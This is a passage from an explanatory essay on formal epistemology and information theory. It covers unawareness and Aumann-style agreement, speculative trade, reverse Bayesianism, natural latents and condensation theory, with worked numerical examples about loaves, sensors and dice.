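| Lawsuit and innovation | $80, $100, $100, $120 | $100 | Neither Ann nor Ben |
| Lawsuit only | $80, $100 | $90 | Ann |
| Innovation only | $100, $120 | $110 | Ben |
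| Neither | $100 | $100 | Ben as Ann imagines him, and Ann as Ben imagines her |

The true state belongs to the richest space, but all the states Ann considers possible belong to the space with only the lawsuit. In each of those states, Ben considers only the single state of the poorest space possible, so Ann knows that he hasn't thought of the lawsuit. She also can't conceive of Ben thinking about an innovation, because he doesn't do so in any state she can imagine.

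An event now includes states from several spaces. The event "there is a lawsuit" contains the state "lawsuit" in Ann's space and both states of the richest space that project onto it. "There is no lawsuit" has the same structure. Neither event contains any state in Ben's space, where the claim that there is a lawsuit is neither true nor false. A claim therefore no longer has to be true or false in every state.

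Agents in this model satisfy all three conditions and still know whatever is true in every state. The impossibility argument fails because the event "Ben doesn't know that he is unaware of the lawsuit" no longer covers every state, even though Ben never knows that he is unaware of it. The event contains only the states that specify whether there is a lawsuit, and Ben considers none of them possible. He can therefore fail to know this event and still know whatever is true in every state.

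Halpern and Rêgo proved in 2008 that the two models can describe the same things about knowledge and awareness, given the two usual restrictions on the lists. The lattice is more convenient for studying disagreement because it contains each agent's own view of the situation. Ann's view consists of the lawsuit space and the poorest space, and she could write it down without learning anything new.

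### Agreement survives for shared events

Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. In the lattice, a common prior consists of one probability distribution for each space, and the probability of a state in a poorer space must equal the total probability of the richer states that project onto it. In the firm example, each of the four states in the richest space has probability 1/4, so "lawsuit" has probability 1/2 in Ann's space and "innovation" has probability 1/2 in Ben's.

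Schipper warns that the word "prior" is misleading, because Ann and Ben never had both possibilities in mind and so did not forget any when they received their private information. This is a stronger form of Faruk Gul's objection to the prior stage.

*Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) proves a version of Aumann's theorem for these models. Christian Ewerhart proved another version in 2001, using a different model in which an agent may be aware of only some of the states.

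To see why agreement survives, suppose it is common certainty that Ann's posterior for an event A is q₁ and Ben's is q₂. Both are certain of this, both are certain that the other is, and so on. Then both can think about A, and each is certain that the other can. At states in the poorest space that can express A, neither agent can be reasoning in a poorer space, because they would then have no posterior for A. The model's rules also prevent them from reasoning in a richer space than the state they are in. So both reason in this one space, where Aumann's averaging argument works as before and q₁ = q₂.

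The theorem therefore covers exactly the events that both agents have in mind. Ann gives the lawsuit a probability of 1/2, while Ben, who has never thought of it, gives it no probability, not even zero. They don't disagree about the lawsuit, but the theorem doesn't imply that they agree either.

### Why Ann and Ben can still trade

Suppose Ben offers to buy the firm for $100 a share. Ann wants to sell because she thinks a share is worth $90 on average, and Ben wants to buy because he thinks it is worth $110. Each assumes that the other has neither possibility in mind, values a share at $100, and so is indifferent to trading. It is therefore common certainty that both are willing to trade, yet each expects to gain $10 a share at the other's expense.

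In an ordinary model with a common prior, this can't happen. If it is common certainty that Ann's estimate is at most $100 and Ben's is at least $100, then the average over M, the cell of the meet, is both at most and at least $100, so it is exactly $100. Both estimates must then be $100 as well, and neither Ann nor Ben expects to gain.

In the lattice, this reasoning works only in the poorest space, where the imagined Ann and the imagined Ben both value a share at $100. The real Ann and Ben reason in richer spaces. Agreement about events carries over to those spaces because the common prior gives an event the same probability in every space that can express it. Indifference to trade does not carry over, because the average value of a share changes from one space to another, as the table shows.

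Their actual estimates of $90 and $110 are not common certainty, so the trade doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem. Agents can usually make their estimates common certainty by announcing them, but that doesn't work here. If Ann said "$90", Ben would try to rule out every state in which she would have said something else. He thinks she would say $100 in every state, so he would have no states left and could learn only that his model is missing something.

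Heifetz and colleagues show that two agents with a common prior still can't have common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade. If they could, there would be a poorest space in which this common certainty holds. Both agents would have to be reasoning in that space, since otherwise the common certainty would also hold in a poorer one. The average value of a share there would then have to be both below and above the price, which is impossible.

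In *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, Meier and Schipper (2014) extended this result to infinite state spaces. They had to assume that the search for a poorest space always ends. Otherwise Ann might think that Ben is less aware than she is, that he thinks she is less aware still, and so on forever.

Heifetz and colleagues conclude that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out this kind of speculation. If Ben must pay a tax of $1 a share, an indifferent buyer would refuse, so a buyer who is willing to trade must expect a gain. But the theorem only rules out common certainty that both are willing. With the tax, Ben would still gladly pay $101 for a share he values at $110, and Ann would gladly sell it for $100 because she values it at $90. The tax does make Ann certain that Ben will refuse. If he makes the offer anyway, her model doesn't specify how she should respond.

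An agent who has never conceived of a possibility might suspect that the other agent has thought of something she hasn't. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people should infer from past surprises that they are probably unaware of something now, and that this may make them reluctant to speculate. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung studied a related model in which people are unaware of objects rather than events. Meier and Schipper report that speculative trade is ruled out in that model both when everyone is certain that they have overlooked nothing and when everyone is certain that they have overlooked something.

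With unawareness, only one direction of the betting test for a common prior holds. A common prior still rules out bets that both agents would expect to profit from, in the sense just described, but Heifetz and colleagues give an example with no such bets and no common prior.

### When someone mentions the missing possibility

Ann can end Ben's unawareness just by asking whether he has considered the lawsuit. His two states, "innovation" and "no innovation", then each split into one with the lawsuit and one without, so he needs probabilities for four states.

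Bayes' rule can't give Ben probabilities for the states he has gained, because it only removes states and rescales the probabilities of the rest. He never gave the new states a probability to rescale.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the possibilities they already had in mind keep their relative probabilities. Karni and Vierø derived this rule from conditions on how a person's choices should change as their awareness grows.

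Suppose a driver's car won't start. He gives a flat battery a probability of 60%, a broken starter motor 30% and an empty tank 10%. A friend mentions the immobiliser, a device that blocks the engine when it doesn't recognise the key. The driver had never heard of it and now gives it 20%. He must divide the remaining 80% among the other three in their old proportions.

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
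| Battery | 60% | 48% |
| Starter motor | 30% | 24% |
| Empty tank | 10% | 8% |
| Immobiliser | – | 20% |

The battery is still twice as likely as the starter motor. If a mechanic then rules out the immobiliser, the driver returns to 60%, 30% and 10% by Bayes' rule, which is why the proposal is called reverse Bayesianism. It provides no reason to give the immobiliser 20% rather than 2%. When the new possibility only splits old states, as in Ben's case, the old states keep their total probabilities, so Ben would still give the innovation 1/2.

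Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can be relevant to how the old ones compare. In one of their examples, someone wonders whether the film at a local cinema, which will be in French or German, is a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She thinks the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so she expects the language to be easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers.

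With some added numbers, suppose she first thought the two genres equally likely. She now gives easy language a probability of 80%, and thinks that 70% of films with easy language are thrillers but only 30% of those with difficult language are. Her new probability of a thriller is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Reverse Bayesianism would have kept it at 0.5. A defender could split the change into two steps. She first becomes aware of language difficulty and keeps her old ratios, then updates in the ordinary way on what she knows about the owner. But she may have already known what the owner was like without seeing that it mattered. In that case she has no new evidence to update on, and only the new concept changes her beliefs. The rule seems safe only when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other, and the person has to judge whether this is true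 before using the rule.

The same problem could arise for Ben. If the lawsuit concerns a patent that the innovation needs, hearing that such a lawsuit is possible should make him less confident in the innovation, even though he has no evidence that anyone will sue.

Suppose instead that the lawsuit has no bearing on the innovation, and that Ann and Ben tell each other about both. They now consider the same four states but may assign them different probabilities. If Ann gives the innovation a probability of 1/2 while Ben gives the lawsuit 1/10, she values a share at $100 and he values it at $108. Each has kept the probability ratios they started with, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and neither has misapplied Bayes' rule. But they lack a common prior on the larger state space, so Aumann's theorem no longer guarantees that they will agree.

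They could try to fix this by each adopting the other's old probability for the possibility that was new to them. Both would then give the lawsuit and the innovation a probability of 1/2 each and value a share at $100. But these probabilities don't determine how likely the two events are to happen together. If the lawsuit and the innovation always happen together or not at all, a share is certain to be worth $100. If exactly one of them always happens, a share is certain to be worth either $80 or $120. Ann and Ben could therefore still give the event "a share is worth $100" any probability from 0 to 1, and their beliefs before the conversation give them no basis for choosing one.

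## When is one agent's concept guaranteed to be expressible in another's?

Ben could add the lawsuit to his model as soon as Ann mentioned it, because he already knew what a lawsuit was. Now suppose two agents have both thought of everything they might observe, and agree on the probability of every combination of observations. They may still explain those observations with different latent variables, and no observation could show whose are right. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent's latent variable must still be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knew the value of the second could work out the value of the first.

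Suppose a baker makes two loaves every morning from one bag of flour, which is equally likely to be rye or wheat. Rye loaves are always dark and wheat loaves always pale. Each loaf also has a 1/2 chance of a cracked crust, independently of the other. Ann and Ben see the loaves but never the flour. Ann explains the matching colours with a latent variable for the kind of flour, and Ben with one for the mill that supplied it. He thinks four mills deliver equally often, two selling only rye and two only wheat.

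Their models give the same probability to every pair of loaves. Ann's variable is a function of Ben's, since each mill sells one kind of flour. But Ben's isn't a function of Ann's, because rye could have come from either of two mills.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be full descriptions of the first and second loaves, including their colour and crust. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent variable might meet.

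The first is *mediation*. A latent variable Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given its value:

P(X₁ and X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

If you don't know the flour, you can infer from a dark first loaf that the second will be dark too. Once you know the flour, the first loaf gives you no more information about the second, so the flour mediates between the loaves. The mill also mediates between them, just as a die's bias mediates between its rolls.

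The second is *redundancy*. A variable Λ′ is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which you could tell from any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph. The type of flour is redundant because either loaf's colour reveals it, but the mill is not redundant, because a dark loaf could have come from either rye mill.

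A *natural latent* is a variable that meets both conditions. The flour is a natural latent over the two loaves, but the mill is not.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Roughly, this is because a redundant variable is something the observables have in common, and anything they have in common must come through the mediator. The general proof uses diagrams and covers any number of observables, but a short calculation is enough for two.

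Take any value λ that Λ might have and any value v that Λ′ might have. Let p be the probability that Λ′ = v given that Λ = λ. Since Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), each of these functions has the value v with probability p. The observables are independent given λ, so the probability that both functions have the value v is p × p. But the two functions are always equal, so this probability is also just p. Therefore

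p = p²,

and p must be 0 or 1. The probabilities of all the possible values of Λ′ add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Anyone who knows λ therefore knows Λ′.

### The guarantee and its converse

Suppose Ann wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Ben's. She doesn't know what his variable is, only that it mediates between the observables and that his model gives the observables the same probabilities as hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Ann's variable also mediates between the observables, she has this guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

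If it is natural, then it is redundant, so by the theorem above any mediator Ben uses will determine it, even if he has never thought about flour. He can compute f₁(X₁) from the first loaf's colour, and because he gives the loaves the same probabilities as Ann does, f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) in his model too.

The converse holds because Ben could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Once he has a full description of the first loaf, he has nothing left to learn about it that could tell him more about the second, so X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂. Ann's guarantee has to cover this case, so her variable must be a function of X₁. Ben could also have used X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

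If Ann had used the mill as her latent variable, she would have had no guarantee that it could be expressed in terms of Ben's. For example, if Ben had used the first loaf as his, he could not have worked out which of the two rye mills she meant.

This converse relies on an unusual Ben, whose only concept for explaining the bread is a complete description of one loaf. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints", so if Ann knew that Ben's concepts were more ordinary, a weaker condition might be enough. Even without a guarantee, the two can translate if they both happen to think in terms of mills.

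The guarantee also applies in only one direction. Ben can express Ann's "rye" in terms of mills, but Ann can't express "the northern mill" in terms of flour. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so they differ only in what Ann and Ben call their values.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real bakers occasionally produce a pale rye loaf, so the theorem would be of little use if it needed both conditions to hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short in bits of *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty:

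H = −(sum over all values of p × log₂ p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly certain. The entropy of a variable Λ′ given another variable Λ, written H(Λ′ given Λ), is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ. It is zero exactly when Λ determines Λ′.

The redundancy error for an observable is the entropy of Λ′ given that observable. With two observables, the mediation error is the number of bits of information that one still provides about the other once Λ is known. The theorem then becomes

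H(Λ′ given Λ) ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂.

To see why, suppose we know Λ but are still uncertain about Λ′. After we observe X₁, our remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the redundancy error for X₁. The uncertainty that X₁ removes is at most the information it provides about X₂ and Λ′ together. That information is the sum of the information X₁ provides about X₂, which is the mediation error, and the information it adds about Λ′ once we also know X₂, which is at most the redundancy error for X₂.

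Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether most flips were heads or tails), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every value of the bias, the coin's chance of heads, equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and Carol would have only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it after seeing the second batch alone.

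Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and biases that close to 1/2 make up about 6% of the possibilities. For those coins, the majority in the other batch is almost equally likely to be heads or tails, so its entropy is about 1 bit. Averaged over all biases, the entropy is about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell use the larger of the two redundancy errors twice and conclude that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. One of the errors is actually zero, so counting them separately lowers this to 0.058 bits.

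In this example, the mediator and the redundant variable are different, and neither is quite a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, but the majority result can account for less than 1 bit. Someone who knows only that most flips were heads would still learn a lot about the second batch from the first. The exact bias accounts for everything the batches share, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Rounding the bias gives something in between. With coarser rounding, the two batches more often point to the same rounded value, but that value leaves out more of the information they share.

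The bound is also useless if Ben's latent variable leaves too much unexplained. Suppose he has no latent variable and just remembers that loaves baked on the same morning match. His mediation error is 1 bit, the amount of information each loaf provides about the other. The bound then allows up to 1 bit of uncertainty about the flour, which is as much as there was to begin with.

### When do exact natural latents exist?

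Two observables have an exact natural latent if and only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the observables are independent given the value these functions share. The table of probabilities for the two loaves illustrates this.

| First loaf | Second: dark, cracked | Second: dark, smooth | Second: pale, cracked | Second: pale, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
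| Dark, cracked | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, smooth | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale, cracked | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Pale, smooth | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The nonzero entries form two separate blocks, and the natural latent is the label of the block. Either loaf shows which block the pair is in. Within a block, the first loaf provides no information about the second, because all the rows are the same. (In general, they need only be proportional to one another.)

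Exact natural latents also appear when a process scrambles some features of a system and preserves others. For example, if someone shakes a sealed jar of red and blue marbles until their order is completely random, the number of red marbles stays the same. You can find that number from the arrangement either before or after shaking, and once you know it, seeing one arrangement doesn't help you predict the other. The number of red marbles is therefore a natural latent over the two arrangements.

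Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any reasonably large region gives nearly the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, the motions of molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region. This is an informal argument that temperature is approximately a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate the approximation errors.

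Wentworth and Lorell had also worked with a weaker kind of natural latent. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples, and both signs change at the same temperature. Once you know one sign, the other gives you no more information about the temperature. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either sign, so the temperature isn't redundant. They call a variable like this a *stochastic* natural latent, and they call a natural latent *deterministic* if each observable determines it. This example also has a deterministic one, which records only whether the temperature is above or below the point where the signs change.

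In the exact case, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, because the probabilities must then form blocks like those in the table. The approximate case has been much harder. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". They later found a fatal flaw in it, and the online version of *Natural Latents* was corrected to say that the problem was still open. A note on the original post now announces a new proof, a year after the first. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, but the result would show that deterministic natural latents exist in more cases.

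### What both agents can compute is what they have in common knowledge

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, X₁ and X₂ are parts of the world that both agents model. The theorem doesn't specify what each agent has seen, which is what Aumann's theorem is about. The two setups can be combined by having Ann see only the first loaf and Ben only the second.

In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined the *common part* of two variables as the most detailed variable that can be computed from either one alone. Its entropy is the two variables' *common information*. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates the idea with two traffic cameras that label passing vehicles. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other distinguishes between "sedan" and "SUV". The most detailed label that both systems can always work out is "light vehicle".

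The common part corresponds to the meet of the two agents' partitions. Ignoring states with probability zero, each value of X₁ is one of Ann's cells and each value of X₂ is one of Ben's. A function of X₁ is constant on each of Ann's cells, and a function of X₂ is constant on each of Ben's. A variable that is a function of both X₁ alone and X₂ alone is therefore constant everywhere Liang's ant can walk, and the finest such variable is the territory the ant is in.

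According to Banerjee and Griffith's *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015), researchers arrived at this structure independently in at least four early works. These include Gács and Körner's paper, a short note Claude Shannon wrote two decades before it, and works by Aumann and by Hexner and Ho. Banerjee and Griffith also point out the link with common knowledge. The value of the common part identifies the cell of the meet that contains the true state, and so determines what is common knowledge.

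If a natural latent exists, it must be the common part, because each determines the other. The common part is redundant by definition, so by the main theorem the natural latent determines it. The natural latent is also redundant, so it is a function of the common part, the finest redundant variable.

So when Ann and Ben each see one loaf, it is common knowledge before either speaks that the flour is rye, and they have nothing to disagree about. The exact guarantee of translation therefore covers only facts that neither needs to tell the other. The concept becomes useful for communication when someone hasn't seen either loaf. If Ann tells a friend like this "rye", he can predict the colour of both loaves, and no further detail about one would improve his prediction of the other.

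### Almost perfect agreement with nothing in common

Two sensors each report a 0 or a 1. Each value is equally likely on each sensor, and the two reports match 99% of the time. Ann reads one sensor and Ben reads the other. Their *mutual information*, the number of bits that one report provides about the other, is

1 − H(1% chance of a mismatch) ≈ 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits,

out of a possible 1 bit. Yet the reports have no common part except a constant. All four combinations are possible, so the ant can walk from any state to any other. If Ann's report is 1, Ben's might be 0, and he would then think that hers was probably 0. Neither report is ever common knowledge.

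Gács and Körner's measure is zero here because of a 1% chance of error, even though the sensors share information. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed measuring instead the least information that a mediator can carry about the two observables. Karakasis and Saad show that the mutual information always lies between the two measures, as it does here.

| Measure | Two loaves | Two sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Gács and Körner: entropy of the finest redundant variable | 1 bit | 0 bits |
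| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Wyner: least information that a mediator can carry | 1 bit | 0.99 bits |

The three are equal if and only if the observables are independent given their common part, which is also the necessary and sufficient condition for a natural latent to exist. In the loaves example, everything the observables share can be determined from either one alone. In the sensor example, a mediator must carry more information than the two reports share, and at least one report does not determine the mediator.

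The sensor example is closer to the usual case. Karakasis and Saad note that the common part is trivial for most distributions of practical interest. For example, it is trivial whenever two measurements follow a joint bell curve, unless they are perfectly correlated.

The approximate theorem does much better here. Suppose Ann uses her own sensor's report as her latent variable. It mediates exactly, as any observable does, and its redundancy error is zero for her own sensor and only 0.08 bits for Ben's. Any exact mediator that Ben uses therefore determines her variable to within 0.08 bits. Requiring agents to be only nearly certain helps with common knowledge in a similar way. If both sensors report 1, this is common p-belief with p at 99%, but not common knowledge.

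Adding more observables makes natural latents rarer. Banerjee and Griffith note that Gács and Körner's common information never increases as variables are added, while Wyner's never decreases. In an example adapted from Karakasis and Saad, three fair coins A, B and C are tossed, and the observables are three photographs, showing A and B, B and C, and C and A. Any two photographs have a natural latent, the coin they both show. The three together have none, because a mediator between them has to determine all three coins, and no coin appears in every photograph. To describe all three photographs, an agent needs several latent variables that each cover part of the data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with models of this kind.

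### What the agents must agree on beforehand

The theorem lets Ann and Ben have entirely different latent variables, but they must assign the same probability to every combination of values of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell allow errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in this condition, and agents who learned from different data will rarely meet it exactly. However, the condition only has to hold for the two observables in question, so Ann and Ben can make different predictions about the weather and still translate each other's concepts of flour.

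They must also divide what they observe in the same way. Suppose Ben groups the observations by property, so that his first observable is the colours of both loaves and his second is the state of both crusts. The colours are independent of the crusts, so he needs no latent variable to explain a relationship between them, and the only natural latent is a constant. He has the same observations as Ann and makes the same predictions, but his model need not contain anything that determines the flour.

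Even a reasonable division can be too fine. One roll of a die gives very little information about its bias, so the bias isn't redundant over single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, since either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. They usually picture observables as separated in space or time. Many agents might divide the world that way, but the theorem assumes that agents share a division and doesn't explain why they would.

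When all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. Ann and Ben still have to find out which of their words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell hope the result will help people communicate with AI systems and help scientists choose concepts that will survive a change of theory. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and its concept is a natural latent over them, then any new theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the parts are related must determine that concept. A scientist could check whether a concept is natural without knowing what the new theory will be. But new theories often replace old ones because they make better predictions, and the guarantee doesn't apply where the predictions differ.

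### Why children learn words so quickly

A small child may learn what "cow" means after seeing only a few cows. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the child must therefore have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word.

Suppose a child's view of a scene consists of a million yes-or-no details. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible views, and the word "cow" could pick out any set of them. If every set were an equally good candidate, each labelled example would settle whether one view counts as a cow and leave all the others open. The child would need more examples than there are atoms in the observable universe. Three examples labelled "cow" or "not a cow" can distinguish between at most eight candidates, so a child who learns the word from three examples must have started with very few candidates.

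Natural latents could be those candidates. A child who has watched animals for a year may already have a variable that explains why the parts of a cow go together, and then only has to attach the word "cow" to it. An adult who has seen similar animals would have an equivalent variable, so both would mean the same thing by the word.

But this can work even when the set of possible meanings is large. If a colleague says "see you at the café", she could mean any of countless cafés, but you both think of the same one because you have similar expectations. A child and an adult could likewise settle quickly on the same meaning out of a vast number, as long as both give most of the probability to the same few. Humans have similar brains and similar early lives, so their priors may well be similar enough.

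Fast word learning is therefore good evidence that people narrow down the possible meanings in advance, but it doesn't show whether they do this by finding natural latents or by having similar priors. Learners with very different priors who make the same predictions would distinguish the two explanations. They should also pick up each other's words from a few examples if people rely on natural latents, but struggle if people rely on similar priors. Children learning from their parents don't settle the question, because both explanations predict that they will learn quickly.

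## Will agents that organise the same data well form the same concepts?

The three photographs of coins have no natural latent, but an agent can describe them easily by keeping a separate latent variable for each coin and noting which two photographs show it. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* studies models of this kind, which divide information among many latent variables and attach each one to the observables it helps to describe. If two agents have each organised the same observables well, the theory gives conditions under which their latent variables must correspond.

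### Filing information so that it is easy to look up

*Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) likens the theory to a library whose card catalogue lists the books needed for each purpose. In a fuller version of this illustration, an information desk keeps its answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor hands over a list of questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The system is judged only by the total length of the notebooks fetched, and shorter is better. The clerk can combine their contents in any way, because the amount of reasoning isn't counted.

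*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate. A fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under different filing systems.

| Filing system | First word | First two words | All three words |
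|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with all three words, and each choice of word in its own | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, but with the topic tagged only with the last two words | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single notebook wastes no space, but a visitor who asks about one word has to read all three. Separate notebooks repeat the topic. Only the third system always reaches the minimum. In the last system, the first word's notebook has to include the topic, because the clerk won't fetch the topic notebook for a visitor who asks only about that word.

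The concept of a topic is worth forming only because visitors can ask several questions at once. If each visitor asked only one, no arrangement would work better than separate notebooks.

### The two scores

In the formal theory, notebooks are latent variables and questions are observables. A latent variable's *scope* is the set of observables it helps to describe. Y(S) is Ann's latent variable with scope S. Many scopes will have no latent variable, or only a constant one. Ann's model must be able to rebuild each observable exactly from the latent variables whose scopes include it.

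For a set Q of observables, the *simple score* is the cost of looking up every latent variable whose scope overlaps Q:

Simple score of Q = sum of H(Y(S)) over all scopes S that overlap Q

This can charge for the same information twice. Suppose Ann stores the topic and also stores each word in full. Looking up the first word then costs 1 + 2 = 3 bits, although the topic already narrows the word down to two. The *conditioned score* corrects for this by charging only for what a latent variable adds to those with larger scopes:

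Conditioned score of Q = sum of H(Y(S) given all Y(T) whose scope T strictly contains S), over the same scopes

The first word now takes 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The conditioned score is never less than H(X(Q)), the entropy of the observables in question, because the latent variables contain enough information to rebuild them. When the two are equal for every Q, Eisenstat calls the model a *perfect condensation*.

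*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits any excess over the minimum into two parts. One is dependence between latent variables that isn't explained by those with larger scopes. Separate notebooks for the first two words have 1 bit of this dependence, because both words reveal the topic. The other is uncertainty that remains about the latent variables once the observables in Q are known. The single notebook has 2 bits of this uncertainty when a visitor asks about the first word, because it also records the choices of the other two words.

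A perfect condensation must therefore meet two conditions. First, each latent variable must be recoverable from any single observable in its scope, just as the topic can be recovered from any word. Second, the latent variables with larger scopes must account for all the dependence between those with smaller scopes.

Some data cannot meet both conditions. Suppose the observables are two fair coins and a lamp that lights when they match. Any two observables are independent, so any variable that can be recovered from either one alone must be constant. Ann therefore can't have a useful latent variable with more than one observable in its scope. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits, but 2 bits would be enough because any two determine the third.

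*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies the scores to 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two larger groups. A model that generates the points one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, scores perfectly on all 36 together but badly on most smaller sets. A model with latent variables for the clusters' shape, the group centres and the cluster centres scores much better on most of those sets. Its scores aren't perfect, because a centre can only be located approximately from a few points.

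### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat first proves that perfect condensations correspond exactly. Let Y⁺(S) be Ann's latent variable with scope S together with all her latent variables whose scopes contain S, and define Z⁺(S) likewise for Ben. If both models are perfect condensations of the same observables, then Y⁺(S) and Z⁺(S) determine each other for every S.

The main step is the argument that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Ann's topic can be recovered from the first word, so it can also be recovered from the latent variables that Ben uses to rebuild that word. The same is true of the second word. In Ben's model, the latent variables for the first word are independent of those for the second, given the ones they share. The shared variables are therefore a mediator, so they determine the topic. Repeating the argument with the third word shows that the topic is determined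 by just those of Ben's latent variables whose scopes include all three words.

The theorem has to include the variables with larger scopes because two agents can describe the details differently. Suppose Ann's latent variable for the first word separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", while Ben's separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Neither variable alone provides any information about the other. But both agents also store the topic, and anyone who knows the topic can translate between the two variables.

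Theorem 6.8 of the paper, the *objectivity theorem*, covers models that aren't perfect. To apply it, we choose some groups of observables, G₁ to Gₖ. Let U be the collection of Ben's latent variables whose scopes overlap every one of these groups. The theorem bounds how uncertain someone who knows U can be about Ann's concept:

H(Y⁺(S) given U) ≤ sum of H(Y⁺(S) given X(Gⱼ)) over the k groups + sum of k − 1 mediation errors in Ben's model

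The first sum measures how well each group of observables reveals Ann's concept. The second measures how much dependence Ben's model fails to explain. Each time we add a group, this second sum gains a term equal to the information that Ben's latent variables for the new group provide about those kept so far, given the variables common to both. With two groups, this is the inequality that Wentworth and Lorell use for approximate natural latents, applied to Ben's latent variables.

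Larger groups reveal Ann's concept more reliably, but more of Ben's latent variables will overlap every group, so the theorem may show only that her concept depends on a large part of his model. Additional groups can narrow U, but each one adds to the error.

### Recovering the biases of dice

In 2026, Eisenstat described three conditions, together called *almost perfect condensation*, under which the bound is easy to use. The first limits the number of latent variables. The second requires that any group of observables containing more than m members of a latent variable's scope reveals that variable, and those above it, to within ε bits. The third limits each mediation error to ε.

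His example uses dice with unknown biases, where each observable is the sum of a few rolls. We can add numbers by supposing there are 20 dice, each equally likely to be fair or weighted so that six comes up half the time. Someone rolls each pair of dice 1,000 times and records only the totals. Ann's latent variables are the 20 biases and, for each total, a variable that records the random variation the biases don't determine. The scope of the red die's bias is the 19,000 totals that include a roll of that die.

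One total reveals very little about the red die. But the average total for a pair will be close to 7 if both dice are fair, 8 if one is weighted and 9 if both are. An average near 7 or 9 therefore reveals whether the red die is weighted. An average near 8 shows only that the two dice are of different kinds, so the red die remains uncertain only if its average with every partner is near 8. Any selection of more than half of its totals will include plenty of rolls with each of at least nine partners, and the chance that all nine are of the opposite kind is 1 in 512. On average, about 0.002 bits of uncertainty remain. The biases are independent of each other, and the totals are independent given the biases, so there is no mediation error.

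Suppose Ben has another almost perfect condensation of the same totals. To find which of his latent variables determine the red die's bias, we try to rule out the others. For each one, we choose the group of all totals outside its scope, so that it can't be in U. This works as long as the group contains more than m of the red die's totals. The latent variables that remain are those whose scopes include all but at most m of the red die's totals. If this takes n groups, the total error is at most (2n − 1)ε. Ben may have thousands of latent variables that each concern a single total, but two groups with no totals in common are enough to rule them all out.

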